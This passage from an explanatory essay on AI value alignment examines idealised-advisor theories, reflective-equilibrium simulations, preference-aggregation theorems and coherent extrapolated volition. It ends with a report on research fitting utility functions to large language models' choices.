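2. A fully informed advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks.
3. An advisor with these capacities may want things for her that she doesn't care about.
4. So what the advisor wants for her may not be good for her.

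Suppose a man freely points out his friends' faults. His idealised advisor needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but an advisor with empathy will probably tell him to stop. If the man has no empathy himself, he may not care about the advice. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because a chocolate-obsessed version of him would.

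Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among her motives. This helps if the blunt man wishes he were kinder, because then he has a reason of his own to listen, but not if he is content as he is.

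Norlin proposes giving the advisor less information. Rosati's arguments target an advisor who knows everything about the person's options, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept one who knows only what the person is capable of knowing. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, shows why a designer might want such a limit. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose perfect world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and computing something for which ordinary humans have no concept. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but his idealised self tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether that self has discovered something valuable or gone wrong. An advisor who knew less would be easier to trust, but someone has to decide how much it should know, and different limits may produce different advice.

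The same facts can lead an advisor to different advice, depending on how vividly the advisor imagines them. Railton's advisor is "fully and vividly informed". In Carlsmith's example, Denny wants to buy a $10,000 piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would probably save several lives. If he saw what saving them meant, he would want to donate. But suppose he then watched an equally accurate film of his daughter discovering music at the piano, and went back to wanting to buy it. A theory that requires vivid information has to specify how vivid each fact should be, which the facts themselves don't determine.

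### The conditional fallacy

Railton's theory was partly a response to a more technical problem. If we define what is good for someone as whatever she would want in ideal conditions, we overlook how those conditions may change what she needs. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. The cinema-goer who would no longer want to look up the starting time is one example. Another is a man who drinks too much. With perfect self-control he would be happy to keep whisky in the house for guests, but as he is, it would be better for him to pour it away.

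Railton avoids the fallacy by asking what the ideal self would want the actual self to want. The man's ideal self knows that his actual self will drink the whisky, so it wants him to want the whisky gone. This answers that problem well, because the advice now takes into account the person's real circumstances, including the weaknesses his ideal self has overcome.

Railton's answer doesn't show that the advisor still has the person's values. Giving the advisor perfect knowledge may also have changed what it cares about, and therefore what it advises. Sobel's contemptuous advisor is already advising the actual person, so Railton's answer doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky suggests having the AI correct for loss aversion. People usually feel a loss two to two-and-a-half times as strongly as an equal gain, which is a source of inconsistent preferences. An AI that corrected this would no longer see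 Clara's ordinary life as a terrible fall from the advisor's own. Another commenter thinks that an advisor who found her life so poor would recommend improving it, because the process that produced the advisor could presumably be used on the real Clara too.

Railton's answer also does not identify the right advisor when there are several. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and will wish she were married if she stays single. Even if both of her possible later selves knew everything about her present situation and wanted the best for her, they would give opposite advice.

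### Two arguments and two endpoints

Two equally well-informed selves can also disagree because they met the same arguments in a different order. Suppose Tess is unsure how much loyalty to her family should count against helping strangers, and gives loyalty a weight *w* of 0.5, where 0 means that it doesn't matter and 1 means that nothing else does. She will meet two arguments, once each:

- Argument A moves *w* halfway to 1, but persuades her only if *w* is at least 0.5.
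- Argument B moves *w* halfway to 0, but persuades her only if *w* is at most 0.5.

If A comes first, her weight rises to 0.75 and B then has no effect on her. If B comes first, her weight falls to 0.25 and A then has no effect. Either way she has encountered both arguments, so both results satisfy a requirement of full information. The example involves no random choice between tied options, which is the only source of path dependence in the Beisbart model.

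The other conditions don't favour either endpoint. Both weights can give Tess complete and transitive preferences, so she can satisfy the expected-utility axioms with either. Both are fixed points, because neither argument moves her any further. Each is also 0.25 away from where she started, so a preference for staying close to her initial commitments can't separate them.

The reflection principle is more demanding, but it doesn't settle the choice either. If the order depends on a coin toss, her expected final weight is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, which equals her present weight, so she satisfies the principle. If she knows that A will come first, the principle requires her to adopt 0.75 now. But from 0.75, A would take her to 0.875, so she should adopt that instead, and so on. Once she knows the order, whichever it is, the only weights that satisfy the principle are 0 and 1, and the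 principle doesn't determine which of these extremes she should adopt.

A designer could add a new condition, that the order of arguments must not affect the result. It isn't enough to make Tess open to both arguments whatever her current weight:

| Order | Final weight if she can be closed to an argument | Final weight if she is open to both |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| B, then A | 0.25 | 0.625 |

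The first argument Tess meets decides the result if she can be closed to an argument, while the last decides it if she is always open. She can avoid this effect of order by calculating both shifts from her starting weight and adding them. A would add 0.25 and B would subtract 0.25, leaving her at 0.5. But this rule assumes that one argument should never change how she takes the next, and people often need one argument to understand another. Making the result independent of order therefore requires a further judgment about how Tess ought to reason.

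### Who chooses the idealising conditions?

David Enoch's paper *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what could justify any such judgment. In a passage reproduced in *Against utilitarianism*, he compares idealisation to checking a watch's battery. We check the battery because we want the watch to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. Someone who thinks that values exist independently of people's attitudes can justify requiring calm and full information in the same way, as conditions in which people detect those values more reliably. But many ideal-advisor theorists hold that the idealised attitudes *make* things valuable. They can't appeal to calm people's greater accuracy, because on their view there are no independent values to detect.

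Carlsmith starts from the view Enoch attacks, which he calls idealizing subjectivism, and looks for another way to choose the conditions for idealisation. He thinks full information is the most promising candidate for a condition that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, because a fully informed agent has all the information the world can provide. Full information would be enough for a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. Extra facts would help it make more paperclips, and a designer could check that the goal hadn't changed. People's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits of thought, so there is no single place to check, and the idealisation is supposed to produce the coherent values that people lack.

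Learning more facts may not settle how much loyalty should matter to Tess. If what she knows now doesn't determine this, it is hard to see why more knowledge of the same kind would. She could turn to reflective equilibrium, but then someone has to choose how much weight to give simplicity and fit. Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that she use whatever balance works in subjects where people can check the answers, such as physics. Carlsmith asks why she should. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply where there is no independent truth to find.

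The alternative is to use the agent's own meta-preferences. If Tess trusts the judgments she makes when calm, her ideal self should be calm. This makes the choice hers, but Carlsmith finds several problems with it. Her meta-preferences may conflict as badly as her other attitudes, or change with the weather or what she had for breakfast. Like Pettigrew, Carlsmith questions why meta-preferences should outrank the others. And if her present meta-preferences settle the matter, she can't be wrong about them, yet people do question a method of reflection when they learn that it would make them abandon something they love.

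Tess might correct her meta-preferences by asking how she would want to be idealised if she were already idealised, but this requires an idealisation to choose the idealisation. She could look for a procedure that she would approve of after undergoing it, but a skilled brainwasher can also produce someone who approves of the brainwashing. She could also appoint supervisors, for example by taking the right answer to be the one that ten copies of her would give after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. But why not use a hundred copies, allow a billion years, or check the checkers? Wherever she stops, she can wonder whether a longer process would have found a mistake.

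Enoch and Carlsmith therefore agree that idealising conditions such as full information and calm need a justification. Enoch's comparison with the watch favours an outside standard, which would give idealisation an obvious purpose and end the regress. An AI designer who accepts this still has to find out what the standard requires, and can't assume that idealised humans would detect it. Carlsmith still holds that a person's standards must ultimately be her own, but gives up the hope that an ideal self could settle them for her. He treats idealised selves as possible advisers. She can trust them to different degrees, but isn't obliged to do something just because they would want it.

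### What this means for coherent extrapolated volition

Extrapolating the volition of humanity may require extrapolating individuals first, so Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) examined whether Sobel's objections also apply to "Personal CEV", the extrapolation of one person's volition. They think the objections may be less serious here because CEV doesn't have to define what is valuable.

Muehlhauser and Williamson test Sobel's four objections against a parliamentary model, an idea they take from Bostrom. An AI simulates many versions of Clara, extrapolated from different moments in her life and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another over what to recommend. The parliament gives the AI a way to combine their conflicting views. Each member lives only one life, so none needs amnesia or risks going mad from it. They conclude that the model avoids three of the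 objections. They are less sure about the fourth, because a parliament of flourishing Claras might still decide that the real Clara would be better off dead.

They also admit that no member will have lived all the lives under discussion, so members may misjudge them. If most of Clara's possible lives would drive her insane, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly insane. A detailed simulation might also be a conscious being to whom the AI has obligations. They conclude only that the force of Sobel's objections depends on how the extrapolation works, and that finding one model that avoids most of them is a reason to expect there are others.

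Someone must decide who sits in the parliament before it can combine Clara's voices. If Tess's parliament has equal numbers of members who met argument A first and members who met B first, it might settle on a weight of 0.5. If the designer happens to simulate more paths that begin with A, loyalty wins. A commenter on the essay asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person, when few people accept that it finally settles conflicts between people.

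The choice of procedure is more urgent under CEV as Nick Tarleton's 2010 paper describes it. Muehlhauser and Williamson quote his view that CEV is meant to extrapolate people's volition once and then act on the result, possibly by producing goals that people would be willing to give to a superintelligence. He also describes a variant in which the AI first extrapolates each person by correcting factual errors and letting them reflect, and the extrapolated people then negotiate a shared utility function. In this variant, Tess has one representative in the negotiations, and whether that representative gives loyalty a weight of 0.75 or 0.25 is settled before anyone else can object. If the AI extrapolates only once, Tess may never get to revisit that weight.

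### Agreement, averages and choice

An AI could act only where all reasonable idealisations of a person agree. Suppose the AI scores an option by adding *w* times its benefit to Tess's family and 1 − *w* times its benefit to strangers. One plan brings her family 10 and strangers 3, and another brings her family 2 and strangers 5. The first plan is better whenever *w* is above 0.2, so both of her possible later selves choose it. If the first plan instead brings her family 6 and strangers 2, and the second brings her family 2 and strangers 6, the two selves disagree and the AI has no instructions.

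Arbital recommends this policy for humanity as a whole. If extrapolated people agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent anyone from turning them into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings. The page also applies the policy to the person with circular pizza preferences. An AI could work out what she would ask for if someone explained the circularity to her. If her answer varied wildly with the explanation, the AI could do something simpler, such as letting her pick her own toppings and making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

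Agreement of this kind can rule out some terrible outcomes. Carlsmith expects his possible ideal selves to differ about a great deal, but he doubts that many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. However, the policy depends on which idealisations count as reasonable. If the designer includes a version of Tess who has been brainwashed, the versions may not all agree on anything, and excluding her requires a value judgment. Waiting for agreement can also do harm, because Tess's family and the strangers may both need help now.

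Averaging always gives an answer. Tess's two endpoints average 0.5, which is where she began. Clara's lives are harder to average, since neither of her ideal selves may want her to spend half the year in a convent and half on tour. Someone also has to set the scale and the weights, as with Pettigrew's average of past and future selves, and this raises the question of which selves should count all over again. Averaging is more attractive when the selves differ only slightly, or when each would rather compromise than risk losing everything.

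Carlsmith answers that the actual person has to choose, at least in part. He denies that she is always trying to discover what some better-informed self has already decided. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, and whatever in him had produced it, even if every idealisation led to it.

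The obvious worry is that the actual person's ignorance and confusion are what made idealisation seem necessary. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano proposes a partial remedy much like his chain of delegates. A person idealises herself in small steps, and the version of her at each step approves the next. He concedes that even the simplest step involves values, because different steps could shift the balance between her conflicting desires. He also expects the method to lose most of its usefulness after a few steps, once she has fixed the most obvious problems and has to face the hard questions directly.

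The best policy for an AI is probably to act on what the idealised versions of a person agree on, where it can, and leave the remaining choices to the person. It could show Tess where each order of argument would lead and let her choose which argument to hear first, although it could still influence her choice by how it described the two endpoints. For decisions that can't wait, the AI would need a default, which it should ask Tess to approve before either argument has swayed her.

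## Would different agents reach the same values, and can their values be combined if not?

Tess's possible later selves disagreed even though they began as the same person. Different people also start with different values, so an AI that extrapolates a whole population's values is likely to find more disagreement, unless reflection brings people together. In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguished two kinds of convergence. Intrapersonal convergence means that one person with one starting point always reaches the same equilibrium, and interpersonal convergence means that people with different starting points all reach the same one. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because if Tess can reach two different equilibria, two people exactly like her can also reach different ones.

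Critics of reflective equilibrium have long complained that it fails to make people agree. Kelly and McGrath argued that this might matter because a good method of inquiry should lead people who follow it faultlessly towards the same view. AI designers have a more practical reason to care whether people converge. If people don't, the AI has no shared result to act on, and someone has to choose how to combine their values.

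### Agents who reflect alone

Freivogel tested both kinds of convergence by running the Beisbart model on 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences. He gave each set to two agents with random initial commitments. All the agents used the same weights as the trolley agent that gave up Switch. He counted only full equilibrium states, because an agent that stops short of full equilibrium is not evidence against the method.

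About half of the 26,000 agents could reach at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% could reach only one, regardless of how the program resolved ties. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and in 27% of those pairs the two agents' equilibria were the same. Freivogel calls this respectable for agents with random opinions, but he expects larger groups to do worse.

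Agents can also move closer together without reaching the same view. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Some of this rise has little to do with agreement, because a pair also counts as incompatible if either agent contradicts herself. Random starting commitments often contain contradictions, which a full equilibrium removes. Average similarity, measured sentence by sentence, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 means identical views. Reflection also drove some agents apart, making 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

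He attributes most of the gain to the demand for systematicity, because it leaves agents fewer attractive theories to choose from. His results for other weights partly support this.

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs with the same result | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
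| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |

The agents in the top row agreed least, but they also gave the most weight to faithfulness to their starting points, which could by itself explain the low agreement. Faithfulness has the same weight in all three of the other rows, and among these only the largest weight on systematicity made much difference to compatibility. When agents agree because they all like simple theories, their agreement doesn't show that the simple theory is right.

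Freivogel also examined the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of arguments, he started an agent from every one of the 2,186 possible non-empty sets of commitments. In a typical set of arguments, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, but only 22 of the equilibria were different. The method therefore rules out most combinations of views, but it doesn't rule out any single view. For every sentence in every set of arguments, some agent reached an equilibrium that accepted it and another reached one that rejected it. Freivogel replies that people who discover such disagreements have a reason to think again, which his agents never do because they know nothing of one another.

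### Agents who meet cases one at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter found much less agreement among agents in their model, in which an agent adjusts a rule as new cases come up. Each case had five yes-or-no features, and a rule consisted of a central case and a limit on how far other cases could differ from it. There were 128 possible equilibria, apart from the two trivial ones of accepting every case and rejecting every case. When ten agents began a run with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria.

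Starting with the same rule helped, but it didn't guarantee agreement, even when the agents also shared their intuitions and met the cases in the same order. Each time an agent resolves a conflict between an intuition and her rule, her choice limits what she can do later. More intuitions led to more conflicts, and so to more disagreement. The agents did well only when they also shared a habit of resolving conflicts in one particular way and a ranking of which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people have so much in common.

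To test whether shared moral insight could make up for this, they arranged the intuitions around a key feature, so that agents were inclined to accept only cases that had it and to reject only cases that lacked it. This helped when agents had intuitions about a few cases, but made no visible difference once they had intuitions about more than a tenth of the cases.

Part of this disagreement comes from a simplification in the model. An agent never reclassifies a case she has settled, which guarantees that she finishes but also makes her early choices permanent. People do change their minds about old cases. Nobody knows whether agents who could do the same would agree more often, and they might never finish.

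### Agents who listen to one another

In a later study, which Brun and colleagues summarise, the same two philosophers let their agents communicate. Seven agents looked for a hidden rule and announced each verdict to their neighbours in a network. An agent used a neighbour's verdict only to break the tie when its own rule and intuition conflicted, or as a prompt to change its rule when it had no intuition about the case.

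Denser networks made agreement on the hidden rule more likely, but still far from certain. When the agents' intuitions covered only the three cases needed to identify the rule, the largest group to find it averaged fewer than two of the seven agents. When the intuitions covered all 32 cases, that group averaged about four. Communication made no difference once every agent had a full set of correct intuitions, since each could then find the rule alone.

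The experimenters built these agents' intuitions around a correct answer. The study therefore measures how well talking spreads information about an answer, and it can't show whether moral questions have one. When the agents talked, their final rule also depended on who spoke first and about which case, so a group that reached consensus might have reached a different one on another run.

### Agreeing on less

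People may not need to share all their values. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. He called this an overlapping consensus. When every citizen is also in wide reflective equilibrium, Rawls calls the equilibrium "full". A full equilibrium state in the Beisbart model is something different.

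Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used a version of the Beisbart model to find out when an overlapping consensus is likely. His simulated societies had four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one conception of justice. Each citizen started with random everyday judgments and no view about justice. Lohse varied how the doctrines related to the conception of justice and ran 70,000 simulations.

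On average, 34.7% of the runs ended with the citizen accepting the conception. The figure rose to 74.5% when all four doctrines implied the conception, and fell to zero when all four contradicted it or all four were neutral. The design made the result for neutral doctrines almost inevitable. The citizens had no opinions about political cases, so a citizen with a neutral doctrine had no reason to accept any view about justice. The result therefore gives little support to Rawls's assumption that people's doctrines must actively support the shared principles. Lohse proposes adding political judgments that people might share from living under the same institutions, and thinks this change is the most likely to overturn the result. He also points out that these figures are rates for individual citizens. A society in which each citizen has a 74.5% chance of accepting the conception may still be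 far from consensus.

### From toy agents to people and machines

Random starting points probably exaggerate how much people disagree, because people share a biology and usually have some culture in common. In other ways the simulations make agreement too easy. Freivogel's agents all use the same weights, know the same arguments and consider the same seven sentences, while people differ in all three respects. He notes that a realistic inquiry can involve more than a hundred sentences, which allows far more ties and rival theories. His percentages therefore can't serve as estimates for real populations, but the studies show that people could follow a reasonable procedure without error and still disagree.

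Agreement between artificial agents could be weak evidence for the values they agree on. Two copies of one AI with the same starting commitments and the same way of breaking ties would always agree, so a million copies would provide no more evidence than one. Agreement between systems that different people had built from different starting points would be stronger evidence, provided the systems hadn't inherited the same mistakes from the same data.

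### Would ideal reflection bring people together?

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that if people knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences, they would have similar beliefs about what matters. He thought that there are truths about what people have reason to do and that people can recognise them, so he expected careful thinkers to find the same ones. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories coincide, and that their defenders had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. He admitted that his view would be in trouble if people still disagreed deeply under ideal conditions.

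Sharon Street expects the values an agent reaches through reflection to depend on the values it starts with. Evolution gave people a tendency to value their children's survival and to return favours. If humans had evolved to live like bees, Street argues, they would have started with very different values, and reflection would have organised those instead. On her view, humans may still converge to the extent that they share a starting point, but machines would not necessarily converge with them.

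The simulations look more like Street's picture, since where an agent ends depends heavily on where it begins. Parfit could answer that the simulated agents lack the one ability his hope depends on, recognising a good reason. They manipulate sentences without knowing what they mean. Actual moral disagreement doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody has yet reflected under ideal conditions. The two philosophers' underlying disagreement is about whether there is anything to discover through reflection.

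Folke Tersman offers a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on this. As Brun and colleagues explain, he starts from the view that you should become less confident in a judgment when someone equally well placed to make it disagrees with you. Suppose two people agree about most trolley cases but disagree about whether a bystander may divert the trolley. If each regards the other as an equal, neither can treat her verdict on that case as a considered judgment, so neither should start her reflection from it. Removing disputed judgments makes their starting points more alike, which makes radically different endpoints less likely.

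Tersman accepts that this has a drawback. People who start with fewer judgments have less to test their theories against, so more theories will fit equally well, and even one person may no longer reach a unique result. It can also be hard to identify one's equals, since someone who disagrees with you about nearly everything may just be a bad judge. Tersman replies that people agree on enough moral principles to recognise competence in one another. That reply works for two thoughtful humans who disagree about trolley problems, but it would help little with someone like Caligula, who shares few of their moral principles.

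In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether future decision-makers will converge on accurate moral views and also be motivated to act on them. People might all recognise what is best and not care enough to do it. The piece introduces Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where they argue that few possible futures would achieve most of what is achievable, but that this alone doesn't make such a future unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. The analogy holds only if enough people aim for the same goal, which MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with compromise.

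### How CEV measures agreement

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal includes three measures for deciding how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is the extent to which the AI can't predict what a person would want. He illustrates it with someone who has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as if she would refuse the banana if she had it but complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain to her what her extrapolated self wants. For Fred the distance is tiny, because one sentence about the diamond would convince him. The distance is much greater for a wish someone could understand only after years of study.

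People's wishes cohere when many of them strongly want the same thing, those wishes are predictable and consistent, and few people strongly oppose them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and more agreement for actions that would constrain the future more narrowly. An AI following humanity's extrapolated volition could thus easily stop people from doing something they would all regret, but could hardly impose one particular way of life on them.

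He didn't provide formulas for these measures or say how much agreement would be enough. A high threshold would make the AI safer for minorities, but the AI would also leave more existing harms in place. If most extrapolated people wanted to end some cruel practice but a large minority strongly objected, the AI might let it continue.

### Three judges, one contradiction

Taking a majority vote on each issue separately creates another problem. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Under the law, he owes them if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

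| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities hold that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it and that he owes nothing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises, in which case he pays, or only on the conclusion, in which case he doesn't. The judges' opinions don't determine which way of voting is right.

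Values can produce the same pattern. A majority of extrapolated people might think that an AI should prevent suffering wherever it easily can, and a different majority might think that insects suffer, while most people reject the conclusion that the AI should protect insects. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can turn every possible combination of consistent individual opinions into a complete and consistent group opinion if it treats all people alike and decides each proposition by the same rule, based only on people's opinions about that proposition.

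So separate reflection isn't enough, even if every person reaches a perfect equilibrium. The group also has to adjust its collective judgments to one another, which means overruling a majority on at least one of them. A designer could merge people's judgments first and run the Beisbart model on the result, but with some weights the model doesn't remove the contradictions an agent starts with.

### What Arrow's theorem assumes

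People's preferences can fail to combine in a similar way. Suppose three neighbours rank three uses for an empty plot of land:

- Ana prefers the park to the clinic and the clinic to the road.
- Ben prefers the clinic to the road and the road to the park.
- Cleo prefers the road to the park and the park to the clinic.

Two of the three neighbours prefer the park to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. Each neighbour's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the person with the pizza toppings.

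The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't solve the problem in general. His theorem covers any rule that combines a finite group's rankings of three or more options into a single complete and transitive ranking. He imposed three conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. And the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how its members rank those two. Arrow showed that any rule meeting these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

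The theorem assumes that the rule must handle any set of rankings. Reflection might make this unnecessary, even if people still disagree. Suppose the only question is how much of the plot to pave, and each neighbour likes an amount less the further it is above or below her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the majority's preferences then can't form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. Rankings can therefore be easier to combine when people disagree about the same question than when they have scattered priorities.

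Arrow also required the rule to use only rankings. Suppose Dev's ranking is park, clinic, road and Eva's is road, clinic, park. Both might like the clinic almost as much as their favourite, which would make it an excellent compromise, or almost as little as their last choice. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on rankings can't distinguish them.

### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

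John Harsanyi used the missing information. In 1955 he proved that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

*U*(group) = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + …

The members' and the group's preferences must all satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The group must be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, and must prefer an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The weights are then all positive.

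Let Dev's utilities be 1 for the park, 0.6 for the clinic and 0 for the road, and let Eva's be 0, 0.6 and 1. If Dev has weight *a* and Eva has 1 − *a*, the park scores *a*, the road scores 1 − *a*, and the clinic scores 0.6 whatever *a* is. The clinic therefore wins whenever *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the clinic were worth only 0.1 to each of them, it would never win.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how large *a* should be. Doubling Dev's numbers would double his influence without changing anything he wants. To set the weights fairly, someone has to compare how much the park matters to Dev with how much the road matters to Eva. Harsanyi believed that people can make this comparison by imagining themselves in one another's position, but an AI that did this would rely on a moral judgment about how much each person's strength of feeling should count.

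The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is certain he will win. At least one of them is wrong, so a group that deferred to their agreement would be making a mistake. Extrapolation helps because people with the same full information would no longer disagree about the probabilities.

The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients. If the group is indifferent between giving it to either patient, independence requires it to be indifferent between choosing one of them outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can treat "received it after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "received it", but this has the same drawback as it did for Broome's traveller.

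A designer who doesn't want to choose weights could treat the population like Nadia, with one utility function per person, and rank one option above another only when everyone's function agrees. This rule doesn't require comparing utilities between people, but it ranks no options for Dev and Eva, because they disagree about every pair.

### Bargaining instead of adding

People who can't agree about values may still be able to trade. Suppose one group wants above all to keep Earth wild, and another wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't care where they are. If the first group gets Earth and the second gets the rest of the solar system, each gets nearly everything it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a future that most moral views would rate highly is more likely to come from bargains like this than from everyone adopting the same view.

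Bargaining doesn't require a common scale, because each side only has to decide whether it prefers the deal to no deal. But what each side can demand depends on what it could get without the other, so a powerful group does better than a weak one with equally good values. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that a group could learn how much its rival hates suffering and threaten to create some unless it gets its way. If the threat worked, the rival would lose much of what it had gained by trading, and if it failed, the group might create the suffering anyway. A designer would need a rule against rewarding threats, which means deciding what each party was entitled to in the first place.

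### Whose values count?

All these methods start from a list of people whose values count. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risks, calls the question of whom to include "standing", and separates it from how to measure those people's values and how to combine them. He argues that designers can't leave any of the three questions to the AI. An AI could ask people who should have standing, but someone would first have to decide whom it should ask.

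CEV as Yudkowsky proposed it extrapolates only humans who are alive now, which leaves out animals, people who aren't born yet and any conscious machines that may exist later. He answers that the AI will care about these beings if people would care about them after reflecting. This might turn out to be true, but the same answer could defend extrapolating only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI, since they too might care about everyone else after enough thought. Most of the people left out wouldn't accept that argument, and the way humans treat farm animals suggests that animals have more cause for concern than those people would.

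Including everyone who can suffer raises more difficulties. It isn't clear what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought faster, or whether the result would still be a chicken's wish. A designer could count the chicken's interest in avoiding pain without extrapolating anything, but would then be assigning it values instead of discovering the ones it has. Digital minds might have clear wishes, but they might also be easy to copy. If each copy of Eva counted as much as Dev, she could get her road by making enough copies of herself. Giving all the copies one shared vote would prevent this, but might be unfair to them once they had lived different lives.

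### Doing without a shared goal

Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 that much work on AI alignment relies on an "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that reasonable people who talked for long enough under ideal conditions would agree on a single ethics. They consider this assumption doubtful and unnecessary, and think designers shouldn't assume that people's conflicting wishes conceal a shared goal. Societies have mostly lived with disagreement by developing conventions about what is appropriate in each setting, and Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to do the same. A joke that suits a comedy forum may be out of place in a classroom, so an AI moderator should follow each community's norms, adapt as they change and answer to several authorities instead of one.

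The criticism from Leibo and colleagues applies more to hopes like Parfit's than to CEV, which is supposed to act only where people's wishes agree. But even CEV has one system decide how far people agree, and Leibo and colleagues would rather spread such decisions among many institutions.

This seems right for jokes and many other everyday matters. It is harder to apply when communities affect one another or when a community mistreats its own members. If a religious group wants its AI tutor to keep quiet about other ways of life, and a child in the group wants to hear about them, the two sides disagree about the local norms themselves. Someone outside the community then needs a moral view to decide whether the child's wishes outrank the group's customs.

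## How coherent are the values of present AI systems, and are they stable under reflection?

A utility function can predict many of the choices large language models make, and it usually predicts a capable model's choices better than a weak one's. But the choices also depend on how researchers ask the question, and models describe their own priorities poorly. Even perfect consistency wouldn't settle whether a model's values would survive reflection, since a model can choose consistently without having examined its values.

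### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then calculated how often the model preferred each outcome.

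They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the standard cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has a mean 1 higher than *y* and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. After fitting these numbers to some of a model's choices, they checked how well the numbers predicted others.

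The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest ones, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, like the pizza toppings, fell below 1%, compared with 25% for a model answering at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

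Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate utilities from a model's internal activity as it read the descriptions, and this too worked better in larger models. The pattern therefore appears in a model's internal activity as well as in its answers, although this doesn't show that the model uses the information to decide.

The larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, agreement among leading models is little evidence that their shared values are good.

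### Indifference, bias and the wording of the question

GPT-4o sometimes chose whichever option came first. Offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000, and always took the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose. They average over the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and the utility functions then fit much better.

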